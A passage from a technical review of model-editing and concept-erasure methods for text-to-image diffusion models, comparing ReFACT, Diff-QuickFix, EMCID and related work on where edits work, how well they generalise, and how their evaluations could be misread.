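Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, confirmed that the single state also appears in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a larger CLIP encoder. They found no such state in SDXL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5, an encoder trained only on text. They concluded that a single causal state arises only when a CLIP encoder is used alone.

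For SDXL, the change may reflect the test more than the encoders. The smaller of its two encoders is the only one in Stable Diffusion 1.x, and it processes a prompt the same way in both models. If the noise enters both SDXL encoders, restoring one layer in one of them leaves the other's vectors corrupted, and the denoiser uses both. Measurements in *TIE* fit this explanation. In both CLIP-L and CLIP-G, the two encoder types that SDXL combines, first-layer attention scores modestly indicate which attribute belongs to which object. After correcting for the distance between the words, the scores for this signal are 0.65 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Editing SDXL would presumably require changing both encoders.

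DeepFloyd differs more fundamentally because its T5 text encoder uses bidirectional attention. Essential information about the subject is therefore held in the tokens after it as well as in the last subject token. A method that restores or edits only one token will miss the information in the others.

In response, Basu and colleagues moved to the denoiser. Their method LocoGen finds the cross-attention layers that control a style, object or fact by feeding a different prompt into a few neighbouring layers at a time. A second method, LocoEdit, then rewrites the key and value matrices of those layers with a ridge regression formula. LocoEdit worked in SDXL but not in DeepFloyd.

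### Edits that work in every layer

Arad and colleagues found that edits at different layers of the encoder can succeed, which suggests that a concept is accessible in more than one place. To choose a layer for ReFACT, they edited the MLP in each of layers 0 to 10. They measured the results on validation sets from TIME, a dataset of edits to default assumptions such as the colour of roses, and RoAD, their own collection of roles and appearances. The overall score is the geometric mean of generalisation and specificity.

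| MLP layer | TIME: efficacy | TIME: overall | RoAD: efficacy | RoAD: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.925 | 0.777 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.761 | 1.000 | 0.905 |
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.810 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.955 | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.906 |
| 4 | 0.915 | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.888 |
| 5 | 0.930 | 0.795 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| 6 | 0.930 | 0.783 | 1.000 | 0.907 |
| 7 | 0.940 | 0.790 | 1.000 | 0.955 |
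| 8 | 0.940 | 0.805 | 1.000 | 0.923 |
| 9 | 0.945 | 0.817 | 1.000 | 0.935 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.816 | 0.996 | 0.934 |

Efficacy was at least 0.91 in every layer. Arad and colleagues chose layer 9 for the TIME dataset and layer 7 for RoAD, but the evidence for those exact layers is weak. On the TIME dataset, layer 9 scored 0.001 higher than layer 10 and 0.007 higher than layer 2. Layer 7 has a clearer lead on RoAD, but that validation set contains only ten edits. The MLP in layer 0, which is in the same block as the attention layer identified by tracing, scored slightly below average on both sets.

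Layers differ in how they trade generalisation against specificity. On the TIME dataset, layer 8 had the highest generalisation (0.807) and the lowest specificity (0.803), while layer 5 had the highest specificity (0.892) and a generalisation of 0.708. Someone who cares most about protecting other prompts might therefore pick a different layer from the one with the best overall score.

Facial expressions followed a different pattern. Arad and colleagues edited each layer to make people show one of six emotions, such as anger or surprise, and generated 50 images per emotion, half of women and half of men. They used the prompts "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", which tend to produce realistic faces looking at the camera. The emotions were most visible after edits to low layers and became less visible with edits to deeper layers. Arad and colleagues took this as evidence that low layers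 encode emotions more strongly. That interpretation assumes that the encoder holds a feature in the same place where editing it works best.

Xiong and colleagues used EMCID to make 100 edits at once and compared different ranges of MLP layers. Editing fewer layers preserved other concepts better but made the edits weaker. Editing layers 0 to 10 gave the best average of preservation and edit strength. For artists' styles, which they found easier to erase, they edited only layers 7 to 10. EMCID can thus remove styles without changing the attention layer that tracing identified as the one place in the encoder where style is recoverable.

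### Copied values and searched values

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments edited different layers and obtained the new values differently. Basu and colleagues edited attention layers with values copied from the destination caption, while Arad and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues edited MLPs with values found by search.

The difference in values could explain the failures by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by the middle of the encoder the vector at "Gogh" has received 9 units of whatever marks the painter, and that the attention layer there adds 1 more. A copied value might make the layer add 0, as it would for "painting". Nine of the ten units would remain, and the picture would hardly change. A search can find that adding −9 works much better, even if the layer would never produce such a value for an ordinary prompt, though later layers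 would complicate this sum. In the first attention layer, a copied value has far less to offset, because only the token's starting vector comes before it and every later layer works from the changed result.

The type of layer could matter too. Arad and colleagues follow a common view that MLPs store knowledge while attention passes information between tokens. If a name is assembled mostly in the first attention layer, there may be little left to edit in later attention layers, while later MLPs still add details.

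Searching for values in attention layers 1 to 11, or copying values into the MLPs, could distinguish between the two explanations. The published layer comparisons for Diff-QuickFix, ReFACT and EMCID include neither test.

The closest evidence comes from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026). Their method, HiRM, changes only the encoder's first block, but it uses gradient training instead of a closed-form solution. They compared different places to set the target when removing nudity. First they trained the block to move its own output for the concept towards random vectors. On a set of risky prompts, the share of unsafe results fell from 24.8% to 0.75%, compared with 7.1% for Diff-QuickFix. But the training also severely damaged results for everyday captions, where the CLIP score fell from 0.310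 to 0.187, compared with 0.273 for Diff-QuickFix.

HiRM still changes the first block but sets the target at the output of the last one. Lee and colleagues report that this removes styles, objects and nudity with little effect on unrelated prompts. They attribute the earlier damage to directly targeting the basic features that the first block produces, which distorts other prompts because many concepts share those features. The result supports judging an edit by the encoder's final output, as the searches in ReFACT and EMCID do. The comparison varies the target but not the block, so it doesn't show whether the first block is the best place for the change.

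### The same dispute in language models

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and edited them with ROME, the method whose formula ReFACT uses. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editors normally change, but ROME still achieved an average success above 96% in every layer they tested except the last.

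The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, while the strength of the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Adding the strength of the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. In layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13.

Tracing and editing may measure different things. To test this, Hase and colleagues designed editing tasks that were increasingly similar to the tracing set-up. In the most similar task, the edit had to make the model give the correct answer even when noise corrupted the subject. Tracing results did predict success on that task, but they explained only about 3% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

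Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. Tracing finds where the information is during an ordinary run, but that may not be the only or best place to change it. They still credit tracing with showing the importance of the last subject token, and ROME works better on average when it edits there. The text-side methods all take their keys from that token too.

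Image models can also be edited in layers where tracing does not locate the concept. Basu and colleagues found that most cross-attention layers in the U-Net were not causal, yet TIME and UCE edit those layers successfully. This is probably because tracing restored one cross-attention layer while the others still received noisy text, whereas TIME and UCE change all of them together.

The language-model result doesn't necessarily apply to text encoders, because GPT-J predicts text and has more than twice as many layers as the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Basu and colleagues compared layers on average and did not test whether tracing predicts the best layer for each concept. But ReFACT's near-uniform efficacy across layers looks very similar to ROME's, and overriding would explain both.

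### Loose features early, combinations later

In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) showed what a layer contains, whereas tracing and editing show only whether it can restore or change a concept. The researchers took the vectors for all tokens after an intermediate block, applied the encoder's final normalisation step, and passed them to the denoiser to generate images as if encoding were complete. They did this for every fourth layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd. People and the model GPT-4V then answered about 66,000 questions on what the images showed.

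Images generated from early layers showed a "bag of concepts", with some of the right objects and colours but not in the right relation. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the final layer put the cake on a cloud. In DeepFloyd, single objects emerged between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between 20 and 24. Common animals such as kangaroos could appear by layer 8, while rare ones mostly appeared only in the top layers. The facial features that make a celebrity recognisable also emerged late.

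Toker and colleagues concluded that some knowledge is spread across layers, contrary to the view that each fact has its own layer. But most of their detailed figures come from DeepFloyd. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the CLIP encoder built up images of animals less gradually, and the first meaningful image was already close to the final one. They also looked at whole blocks, so they could not separate attention from MLPs. The method reveals only what the denoiser can use, so it could miss a rare animal that an early layer contains in a form the denoiser cannot yet use.

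The order in which features appear helps to explain why the tracing and editing papers favoured different layers. The tracing captions described common objects, familiar styles and plain colours, which an early layer could supply as separate features. An emotion may be a feature of the same kind. "The Prime Minister of Japan" is harder because the encoder has to combine several words to identify one person, and the details of a face form in late layers. This would fit with layer 7 being ReFACT's best layer for RoAD, though the match is tentative because the validation set was small.

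Artists' styles fit this pattern less well. Basu and colleagues recovered them from the first attention layer, but EMCID erases them in layers 7 to 10. An editor can apparently overwrite a feature well after it has formed, as long as the new value accounts for what the earlier layers have added.

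## ReFACT: changing one fact in one layer

Arad and colleagues designed ReFACT to correct facts that go out of date, and presented it at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in June 2024. They adapted it from ROME, a method for editing language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME and reported that edits to GPT-2 XL worked best in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject.

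### Changing the president

To make Stable Diffusion draw Joe Biden for "The President of the United States", the editor supplies that phrase, the new answer "Joe Biden", and the old answer "Donald Trump". ReFACT turns these into a key and a value.

ReFACT computes the key from several prompts that contain the phrase, such as "An image of the President of the United States". It encodes each prompt, records the vector that enters $W_{proj}$ at "States", and averages these vectors. Words before the phrase affect the vector at "States", so a key from a single prompt would partly reflect that prompt's wording.

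For the value, ReFACT encodes "Joe Biden" with the unedited encoder and keeps the end-of-text vector as the target. It then searches for a vector $v$ that can replace the layer's output at "States" and bring the end-of-text vector of the president prompt close to this target. The loss is contrastive, which means that the president prompt has to end up nearer to the target than other texts are. Arad and colleagues use 20 of these, including "Donald Trump" and unrelated prompts such as "A cat". The first version of their paper gives the loss as

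$$\frac{\exp d\big(E(t),\, E_v(x_1)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp d\big(E(t),\, E_v(x_j)\big)},$$

where $t$ is "Joe Biden", $x_1$ is the president prompt and the remaining $x_j$ are the contrastive texts. $E$ gives the end-of-text vector, $E_v$ gives it with $v$ in place, and $d$ is the ordinary straight-line distance.

This loss depends only on differences between distances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all 20 contrastive texts are at distance 10 from "Joe Biden". If the president prompt is also at 10, the loss is 1/21, or 0.048. Moving the prompt to 7 lowers the loss to 0.0025, but the loss would be the same with the contrastive texts at 20 and the prompt at 17. The prompt can therefore reach a low loss by being clearly nearer to the target than the other texts, even if it is still far away, so the stopping point of the search matters. Arad and colleagues allow at most 100 steps and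 stop early at a probability threshold of 0.99. Lower thresholds gave images that looked less like the target.

ReFACT also tried a loss without contrastive texts, which only minimised the distance to the target, but it worked less well in preliminary experiments. Straight-line distance beat cosine similarity in every experiment, although CLIP itself is trained with cosine similarity. One likely reason is that cosine similarity ignores vector length, which can matter when the denoiser uses the vectors.

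ReFACT then uses the rank-one formula to write the key and value into $W_{proj}$, in layer 7 for facts like this one.

A ReFACT edit changes about 2.4 million weights, while TIME changes about 19 million. ReFACT is much slower, however, taking up to two minutes per edit on one NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card. The search presumably takes nearly all of that time.

The target can also be a picture, which ReFACT encodes with CLIP's image encoder. This helps when words don't capture the desired look, for example when a new actor takes over a television role. But the edit also picks up unwanted details from the picture. When Arad and colleagues used a photograph to change "a doctor" into a female doctor, the generated doctors also had similar hair, skin colour and poses. Text targets generalised better and gave more varied images.

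### Two datasets and a two-way judge

The TIME dataset has 147 edits to default assumptions, but Orgad and colleagues kept only the 104 whose new attribute Stable Diffusion could already draw when the prompt spelled it out. For each of these, a CLIP classifier recognised the attribute in at least 80% of the images. The scores therefore apply to edits that introduce attributes the model could already draw.

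Arad and colleagues added RoAD, the Roles and Appearances Dataset, with 100 edits. A role edit changes who fills a position, such as "The Prince of Wales" from Prince Charles to Prince William. An appearance edit changes the whole look of a thing, for example by making an apple look like an avocado. (The paper counts 46 roles and 64 appearances, which makes 110. The extra ten may be the validation set.)

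Each entry in either dataset has five prompts whose images should change after the edit and five whose images should not. In the Prince of Wales entry, "The Prince of Wales in the park" should now show William, while "Prince Harry" should still show Harry. Arad and colleagues edited a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for every entry and generated one image per prompt with each of 25 random seeds, for a total of 275 images per edit, including those for the edit prompt itself.

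As in the TIME paper, a CLIP model then judged whether each image was closer to the old description or the new one.

This two-way choice makes the test easy to automate, but it can miss other changes to the image. After an edit to "dog", an image of a wolf passes as long as it looks more like "a wolf" than "a green wolf", even if the wolf has become misshapen or the background has changed. Specificity here therefore measures only whether the edit spread to neighbouring concepts.

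### Results against TIME

Two of ReFACT's three authors, Orgad and Belinkov, had also written the TIME paper, so they knew the competing method well. The table includes the unedited model and an "oracle", the same model with the new answer stated in the prompt.

| Dataset | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME dataset | Unedited | 4.3% | 6.2% | 95.7% | 12.7 |
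| TIME dataset | Oracle | 97.0% | 93.3% | 95.7% | 12.7 |
| TIME dataset | TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 76.0% | 12.1 |
| TIME dataset | ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 79.2% | 12.5 |
| RoAD | Unedited | 1.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% | 12.7 |
| RoAD | Oracle | 98.1% | 96.7% | 99.4% | 12.7 |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% | 17.6 |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% | 12.5 |

On RoAD, ReFACT beats TIME by at least 20 points on every editing score. Part of this gap comes from using TIME for edits it was not designed to make. TIME pairs each token in the source prompt with the same token in the destination prompt. For "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses", it pairs "roses" with "roses" and drops "blue", but the vector for the second "roses" still carries the influence of "blue" before it. "The Prince of Wales" and "Prince William" share only "Prince", so most of their tokens can't be paired.

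Arad and colleagues had to modify TIME to run it on RoAD, and the modified version sometimes left the model unable to generate coherent images, which its higher FID reflects. The RoAD result shows that ReFACT can make a kind of edit that TIME can't make reliably, but it is poor evidence that the text encoder is a safer place to edit than cross-attention.

The TIME dataset gives a fairer comparison because it contains the edits TIME was designed for. ReFACT's advantage in specificity there is only 3.2 points, and each score has a margin of about two points. Both methods did considerable damage to images of neighbouring things. After a ReFACT edit, about one in five of these images looked more like the altered version, compared with about one in 23 for the unedited model.

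ReFACT's clearest gain over TIME on this dataset is in generalisation, where it scores 24 points higher. Its specificity is about the same as TIME's, even though an edit that affects more related prompts would normally affect more neighbouring concepts too.

Tuning TIME would probably not close the gap, because a small gain in specificity comes with a large loss of generalisation. Orgad and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the penalty on changing the weights, from 0.01 to 100,000 on their eight validation edits. Generalisation peaked at 67.8% at their chosen setting of 0.1, where specificity was 65.4%. At 100,000, specificity rose only to 74.5%, while generalisation fell to 33.1%. They used a smaller CLIP model as the judge, so these numbers aren't exactly comparable with those in the table.

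ReFACT's specificity is 95.4% on RoAD but only 79.2% on the other dataset. The unedited model also does better on RoAD, so that test is somewhat easier to pass, but the type of edit probably matters more. A change to the colour of dogs can spread to wolves and still leave them recognisable as wolves, whereas Prince Harry would have to turn into somebody else for an edit to spread to him. The 95.4% shouldn't be taken as a general estimate of how well ReFACT leaves other prompts unaffected.

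After Arad and colleagues changed "Canada's Prime Minister" to Beyoncé, the prompt "Canada's PM giving a speech" produced an image of Beyoncé in front of a Canadian flag, even though the prompt abbreviated the title. After they changed "apple" to an avocado, the prompt "An apple and a lemon" still produced two different fruits. On the TIME dataset, ReFACT's efficacy even slightly exceeded the oracle's.

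An edit can work better than a prompt. When asked for the footballer Lionel Messi playing basketball, the unedited model often adds a basketball to a football match. With ReFACT, the whole setting changes, including the court and sometimes the uniform.

### Same place, different edit

ReFACT and TIME differ in more than where they edit, and two controls in the paper help to separate the differences.

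For one control, Arad and colleagues altered TIME to make it work more like ReFACT. The altered versions reached a specificity of 0.94 to 0.96 but lost generalisation. An edit in cross-attention can therefore protect neighbours about as well as ReFACT does, if the editor accepts that fewer related prompts will follow the change. (It's hard to say exactly how far the altered versions fall behind overall, because the paper gives ReFACT's combined score on the validation set as both 91.0 and 95.8.)

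In the other control, Arad and colleagues changed the same MLP matrix as ReFACT but used ordinary fine-tuning instead of the closed-form solution, and other objects vanished from the images. Restricting the edit to a small part of the text encoder is therefore not enough to prevent such damage. The closed-form solution also limits how much the outputs for ordinary text can change, which plain fine-tuning does not.

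Orgad and colleagues had found something similar when they fine-tuned the text encoder as an alternative to TIME. They tried seven strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The best gave 57.9% generalisation and 47.4% specificity, worse than TIME on both. Each edit took ten minutes, and many images no longer looked realistic.

These controls suggest that ReFACT's good trade-off comes from combining the location with a particular kind of edit, but they don't show which of the two matters more.

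### Many edits in one model

Keeping a model up to date would require many edits to the same weights. Arad and colleagues made 90 edits in sequence, alternating between the two datasets, and found that efficacy, generalisation and specificity stayed close to those of edits made separately.

TIME does much worse in this situation. When Orgad and colleagues solved for 82 edits together, efficacy stayed at 89% but specificity fell to 47%. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) applied TIME's edits one after another, and the model degraded until it produced only noise.

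He and colleagues also ran ReFACT on RoAD, making all the edits one after another without resetting the weights. Efficacy was 92.3% and generalisation 83.5%, both close to the original results. Specificity fell 17 points, from 97.5% for the unedited model to 80.4%, whereas Arad and colleagues measured a drop of four points for separate edits.

The drop may overstate the damage. He and colleagues point out that in the TIME dataset, a prompt that should stay unchanged under one entry can be the target of another. For example, if one edit turns pedestals into wooden pedestals, a later test may count the wooden pedestal as damage from an edit to "plinth". They removed 27 entries from the TIME dataset to make it suitable for sequential edits, but they don't describe a similar clean-up for RoAD. They also used a smaller CLIP judge and eight images per prompt. Still, their measurement is independent,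 and it weakens the claim that many edits do little damage.

EmbEdit, a method that He and colleagues developed and compared with ReFACT, changes only a word's starting vector in the encoder's lookup table. It finds the new vector by gradient descent in about 0.4 seconds, while ReFACT took an average of 90 seconds on their hardware. On RoAD, EmbEdit's efficacy and generalisation were within about a point of ReFACT's, and its specificity was higher, at 88.2%. After an EmbEdit edit, a prompt that doesn't contain the edited word gives exactly the same image as before.

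EmbEdit's weakness is that the word it edits can belong to many phrases. When He and colleagues used it to change "ice cream" to strawberry ice cream, the ice in images of "a bucket of ice" turned red as well. ReFACT made the same edit without colouring ordinary ice, probably because its key comes from "cream", where the encoder has already combined the two words, and a prompt with "ice" alone contains nothing very similar. This is a reason to edit inside the encoder, despite the risk to prompts that don't contain the phrase.

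### Changing glasses changes the face

ReFACT's most serious failure involves small changes to people. When Arad and colleagues edited the model to show a celebrity wearing glasses, the glasses appeared, but the whole face changed into someone else's. TIME changed less and preserved the person's features much better. Arad and colleagues tried editing other layers with ReFACT, but the problem persisted.

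The methods' targets may explain this. TIME starts from the same word in two slightly different prompts, so its new keys and values remain close to the old ones. ReFACT replaces the layer's entire output at the last token of the name. Its search tests only whether the end-of-text vector is near the target, and the loss has no term for preserving the nose or jaw, so many different faces with glasses may qualify.

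The same tendency probably helped with the Messi edit. Changing most of what the model associates with a name can move him from a football pitch to a basketball court, but it changes too much when only one detail should be different. ReFACT is better suited to replacing a whole identity, as in the president example, than to adjusting one.

The main scores could miss this failure. Suppose the old description is the celebrity's name and the new one adds "with glasses". A picture of a stranger in glasses may well match the new description better than the old one, and so count as a success. ReFACT's efficacy of 98.2% on the TIME dataset shows that the requested attribute nearly always appeared, but not that the rest of the subject stayed the same.

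### Updating, personalising and erasing

Arad and colleagues also compare ReFACT with DreamBooth (2022), a popular way to teach a model about a particular person or object. DreamBooth fine-tunes the model on three to five pictures of a subject, such as someone's pet, and ties the subject to a unique identifier that users then put in their prompts.

Arad and colleagues regard such personalisation as a different task. It attaches a subject to one word, while an updated fact should also appear when the prompt is worded differently. A made-up identifier for the new president would not change what the model draws for "The President of the United States" or "the US president".

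But DreamBooth can introduce a subject the model has never seen, while ReFACT with a text target depends on what the model already knows. Arad and colleagues found that text targets worked best for people the model draws well, such as Joe Biden. If a country elects someone who was unknown when the model was trained, redirecting the office's title to that person's name will not produce the right face. Orgad and colleagues measured the same dependence for TIME, whose success on an edit had a correlation of 0.73 with how well the unedited model drew the intended result when prompted for it.

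ReFACT's results also depend on a pipeline in which the text encoder produces exactly the vectors the denoiser takes as input. Some newer systems use one language model both to answer questions and to guide image generation. Gao, Yang and colleagues (*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, 2026) applied language-model editing methods, including ROME's successor MEMIT, to three of these systems. They edited 2,971 subjects, for example making apples blue, and checked both the text and the images each model produced.

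The edits changed the text far more often than the pictures. In the best case for images, the model gave the new answer in text for 76.3% of edits but showed it in only 18.5% of images. Gao and colleagues conclude that a change large enough to alter the next word can fail to alter the picture because it is too weak or points in the wrong direction. One remedy was to have the edited model write out the relevant fact before generating the image. In a model called Ovis-U1, this raised the share of correct images from 9.7% to 28.3% with the best editing method.

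They did not test ReFACT. Its search has an advantage over those editors because it adjusts the value using the encoder's final output, which is much closer to what the image model receives. Their judge was also stricter, since it had to decide whether the image showed the new fact instead of choosing the closer of two descriptions. Even so, given the gap, ReFACT's scores on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry over to such systems.

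These scores also don't measure how well ReFACT would remove unsafe or unwanted content. The prompts whose images should change are ordinary rewordings, not attempts to get around the edit. Role edits even have the opposite goal from erasure. After an edit changes the president to Joe Biden, Arad and colleagues expect the prompt "Donald Trump" to keep producing images of Donald Trump.

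## Diff-QuickFix: removing a concept through the first attention layer

Basu and colleagues built Diff-QuickFix to remove artistic styles and objects and to update facts. They released it in October 2023, four months after ReFACT, and presented it at ICLR in 2024. It edits the first self-attention layer, the only place in the encoder where their tracing experiments located concepts. It doesn't search for the new value.

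### From two captions to a new matrix

To remove Van Gogh's style, Basu and colleagues pair the caption "Van Gogh" with the caption "painting". The edit then takes three steps.

1. Run "Van Gogh" through the first attention layer, stopping just before the output matrix $W_{out}$. The vector at "Gogh", the last subject token, is the key.
2. Run "painting" through the same layer, this time including the original $W_{out}$. The output at "painting" is the value.
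3. Solve the ridge equation for a new $W_{out}$ that sends the key close to the value, and put it in place of the old one.

Diff-QuickFix does not change the layer's three other weight matrices, which determine how much each token draws on the others and what it takes from them. $W_{out}$ is a 768 × 768 matrix with about 590,000 weights, a quarter of the number that ReFACT changes.

The edit takes less than a second and uses no images. In principle it doesn't need the rest of the encoder, because this layer's keys and values can be obtained from the starting vectors with very little computation.

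To remove ten concepts, an editor adds ten pairs and still solves once. Using several captions for the same concept may also help, since the key at "Gogh" varies somewhat with the words before the name and the name's position in the prompt.

### Why it resembles redefining a word

Basu and colleagues did not test why the edit carries over to new prompts, but the architecture suggests that it works much like redefining a word. When a prompt enters the first attention layer, the vector at "Gogh" contains only the token and its position. The layer then mixes in the earlier tokens only once, so the key at "Gogh" should be similar in "a painting of a wheat field by Van Gogh" and "Van Gogh style painting of a tree", and the new matrix should redirect both.

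An edit in the first layer comes before most of the mixing between each token and its context, which happens in later blocks. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* notes that in "An image of Church", the final vector for "Church" also carries weak information from the words around it. The paper gives this mixing as one reason why its own edit slightly changes concepts that it should preserve exactly.

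The edit also redirects copies of the name at other tokens. The end-of-text token and the padding can draw on "Gogh" within the first attention layer, before the edited vector at "Gogh" exists. But their averages pass through the same new $W_{out}$, and because that matrix is linear, it redirects the "Gogh" component of each average in proportion to its share.

The redefinition is incomplete because the attention layer adds its output to the token's starting vector. After the edit, the vector at "Gogh" is the starting vector for "Gogh" plus roughly what the layer would have added for "painting". This can be enough to remove the concept because, as the tracing experiments suggest, later layers rely heavily on what this layer adds.

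If this account is right, the edit does not directly affect other names for the same concept. A painting's title shares no tokens with the painter's name, so its keys probably overlap little with the key at "Gogh". Basu and colleagues list "Starry night painting" as a prompt that the Van Gogh edit does not handle.

The opposite problem arises when unrelated phrases share words. "The President of the United States" and "a map of the United States" both end in "States", which is the last subject token of the first phrase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first phrase's key is 50% "States", 30% "United" and 20% "President", and that the second's has "map" in place of "President". If the words contribute perpendicular vectors of equal length, the ridge edit moves the layer's output for the map phrase 89% as far as its output for the president phrase, and in the same direction. "Gogh"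 is a much safer target because it appears in hardly any other phrase. The two phrases should be easier to tell apart in later layers, where the encoder has combined the words more fully.

Some concepts have no single word to redefine. Lee and colleagues found that Diff-QuickFix handled styles and objects well but harmed ordinary prompts when used to remove nudity. They suggest that nudity is more abstract and often emerges from a combination of cues, such as posture and how much skin is visible. For their own method, they defined nudity with a list of terms that includes "bare" and "exposed". Redefining those words in the first layer could easily affect prompts for bare trees or exposed brick.

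### Removing styles and updating facts

Basu and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took ten concepts and their prompts from earlier work on removing concepts:

- five artists (Van Gogh, Monet, Salvador Dalí, Greg Rutkowski and Jeremy Mann)
- five objects and characters (cat, grumpy cat, Nemo, R2D2 and Snoopy)

They then measured the CLIP score between each edited model's images and the name of the removed concept. The scores fell for both styles and objects, and the example images suggest that the edit redefines the word. After R2D2 is removed, for instance, the model draws a generic robot.

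For updates, they chose five offices and gave each a new holder: the president and vice president of the United States, the British monarch, the president of Brazil and the captain of England's Test cricket team. The unedited model already drew a specific person for three of these. For the vice president it drew a mix of American politicians, and for the captain a random English cricketer, so these two edits tied each phrase to a specific person for the first time. The edit for the monarch used the name "Prince Charles", although he had been king for over a year. This was probably sensible, since the new name has to be one the model already associates with the right face.

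Basu and colleagues illustrate the scores with the American presidency. The score for the old answer, Donald Trump, fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while the score for the new answer, Joe Biden, rose from 0.22 to 0.29. CLIP scores have a narrow range in this test, so small differences matter. Before the edit, pictures of Trump scored 0.22 against Biden's name, so the score of 0.23 for Trump's name after the edit is about what a picture of somebody else would get. By this measure, the edit replaced Trump almost completely.

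### Ten concepts, then fifty

Basu and colleagues next removed all ten styles and objects with one solution. The scores for the removed concepts were lower than in the unedited model and similar to those after separate edits.

The test prompts for the ten-concept model name the concept explicitly, in varied wording and positions. Some Dalí prompts also include a painting's title, such as "the persistence of memory painting in the style of salvador dali". The title comes before the name, so the changed vector at "dali" cannot affect it. Basu and colleagues still report that the model could no longer produce his style from these prompts. Apparently, either the redirected name and the tokens after it outweighed the title, or the title alone was a weak cue for his style.

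They also removed the styles of fifty artists at once, chosen from a list of those Stable Diffusion imitates best. Most are painters, but the list also includes the photographer Ansel Adams and the architect Zaha Hadid. With prompts of the form "Landscape painted in the style of" followed by a name, the average score against the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21.

This is good evidence that the names lost their effect, but it is little evidence of the quality of the new images, because a pleasant landscape in no particular style and a spoiled image would both score low against "Monet". FID or a CLIP score on everyday captions could have helped distinguish the two, but Basu and colleagues relied on example images instead. They checked for side effects only after removing single concepts, so they didn't measure how fifty simultaneous edits affected other artists' styles.

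### The check on nine other concepts

After each single edit, Basu and colleagues generated images of the other nine concepts and scored how well each image matched its full caption. After removing Van Gogh, for example, they tested Monet, the three other artists, and the five objects and characters. The average score was essentially the same as for the unedited model. They concluded that the edit does not harm surrounding concepts.

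An average over nine concepts can hide the loss of one. Suppose an edit to Van Gogh removed Monet's style as thoroughly as the fifty-artist edit removed its targets, a drop of 0.08. If the other eight concepts were unchanged, the average would fall by less than 0.01, which would be hard to see on a chart.

Even that figure is generous, because the captions describe more than the style. For "Rocks in the ocean, in the style of Monet", an image with rocks and an ocean matches much of the caption whether or not it looks like a Monet. CLIP score also distinguished images poorly in the same work's tracing experiments, where Basu and colleagues observed only a small difference in score between images that followed the caption and images that did not, so they asked people to help set the threshold.

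The choice of concepts also made the test fairly easy. If the edit redefines words, its side effects should follow shared words more than shared appearance. "Monet" and "Van Gogh" have no token in common, even though both artists painted landscapes with visible brushstrokes. Prompts that share words with the edited concept would test this more directly, such as "Van Dyck" after an edit to "Van Gogh", or "a map of the United States" after an update to the president. The nine concepts include neither of these, nor any ordinary scenes without a famous name.

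One pair of concepts in the set, "cat" and "grumpy cat", shares a word. When the editor removes "cat", "grumpy cat" is among the nine concepts that are supposed to stay unchanged. If the model still generates grumpy cats, the removal of cats has failed to generalise, but if it doesn't, the check counts that as damage. A stable average is therefore ambiguous for this pair.

The result rules out a general collapse after a single edit, since damage to all nine concepts would have lowered the average. It is much weaker evidence that the edit spares concepts similar to the edited one. Basu and colleagues compared the edited model only with the unedited one, so it remains unclear whether Diff-QuickFix protects other prompts better than competing methods do.

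### Faster than fine-tuning

In tests of concept removal, Diff-QuickFix reached similar scores against the removed concepts to two methods from earlier in 2023, Concept Ablation and Concept Erasure (also called ESD). Both earlier methods fine-tune the U-Net on data that the original model generates. This fine-tuning is slow because every step has to pass gradients back through the U-Net.

Basu and colleagues report a thousandfold speed-up. In their chart, Diff-QuickFix takes one second and the two baselines take about 6 and 6.5 minutes, which makes it 360 to 390 times faster. A thousandfold speed-up would require an edit to take about 0.4 seconds, which is compatible with their claim of "under a second".

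The edit also needs little memory. Lee and colleagues later recorded 1.6 GB for Diff-QuickFix, 6.5 GB for UCE, 9.5 GB for Concept Ablation and 16.3 GB for ESD. Diff-QuickFix probably uses so little because the new weights can be solved for without loading the denoiser.

Diff-QuickFix is fast because it skips ReFACT's slow search for a value. The speed doesn't come from editing the text encoder, since TIME edits cross-attention about as fast.

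### The larger encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1

Basu and colleagues also tried the edit on Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose CLIP text encoder, ViT-H, has 46 layers instead of 24 by their count, which treats attention layers and MLPs separately. The same edit to the first attention layer removed Van Gogh, Monet and R2D2.

Basu and colleagues call these results "initial" in their appendix and show them as example images, without scores or a check on other concepts. All the examples they name are removals. Updating a fact would probably be a harder test, since the meaning of a phrase such as "The President of the United States" comes from several common words together.

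## EMCID: editing hundreds of concepts at once

EMCID searches for each concept's value, as ReFACT does, and then solves for all the concepts together. Xiong and colleagues developed it because editing concepts one after another degrades models, and because UCE, which also solves for many concepts at once, loses image quality beyond about 100 concepts.

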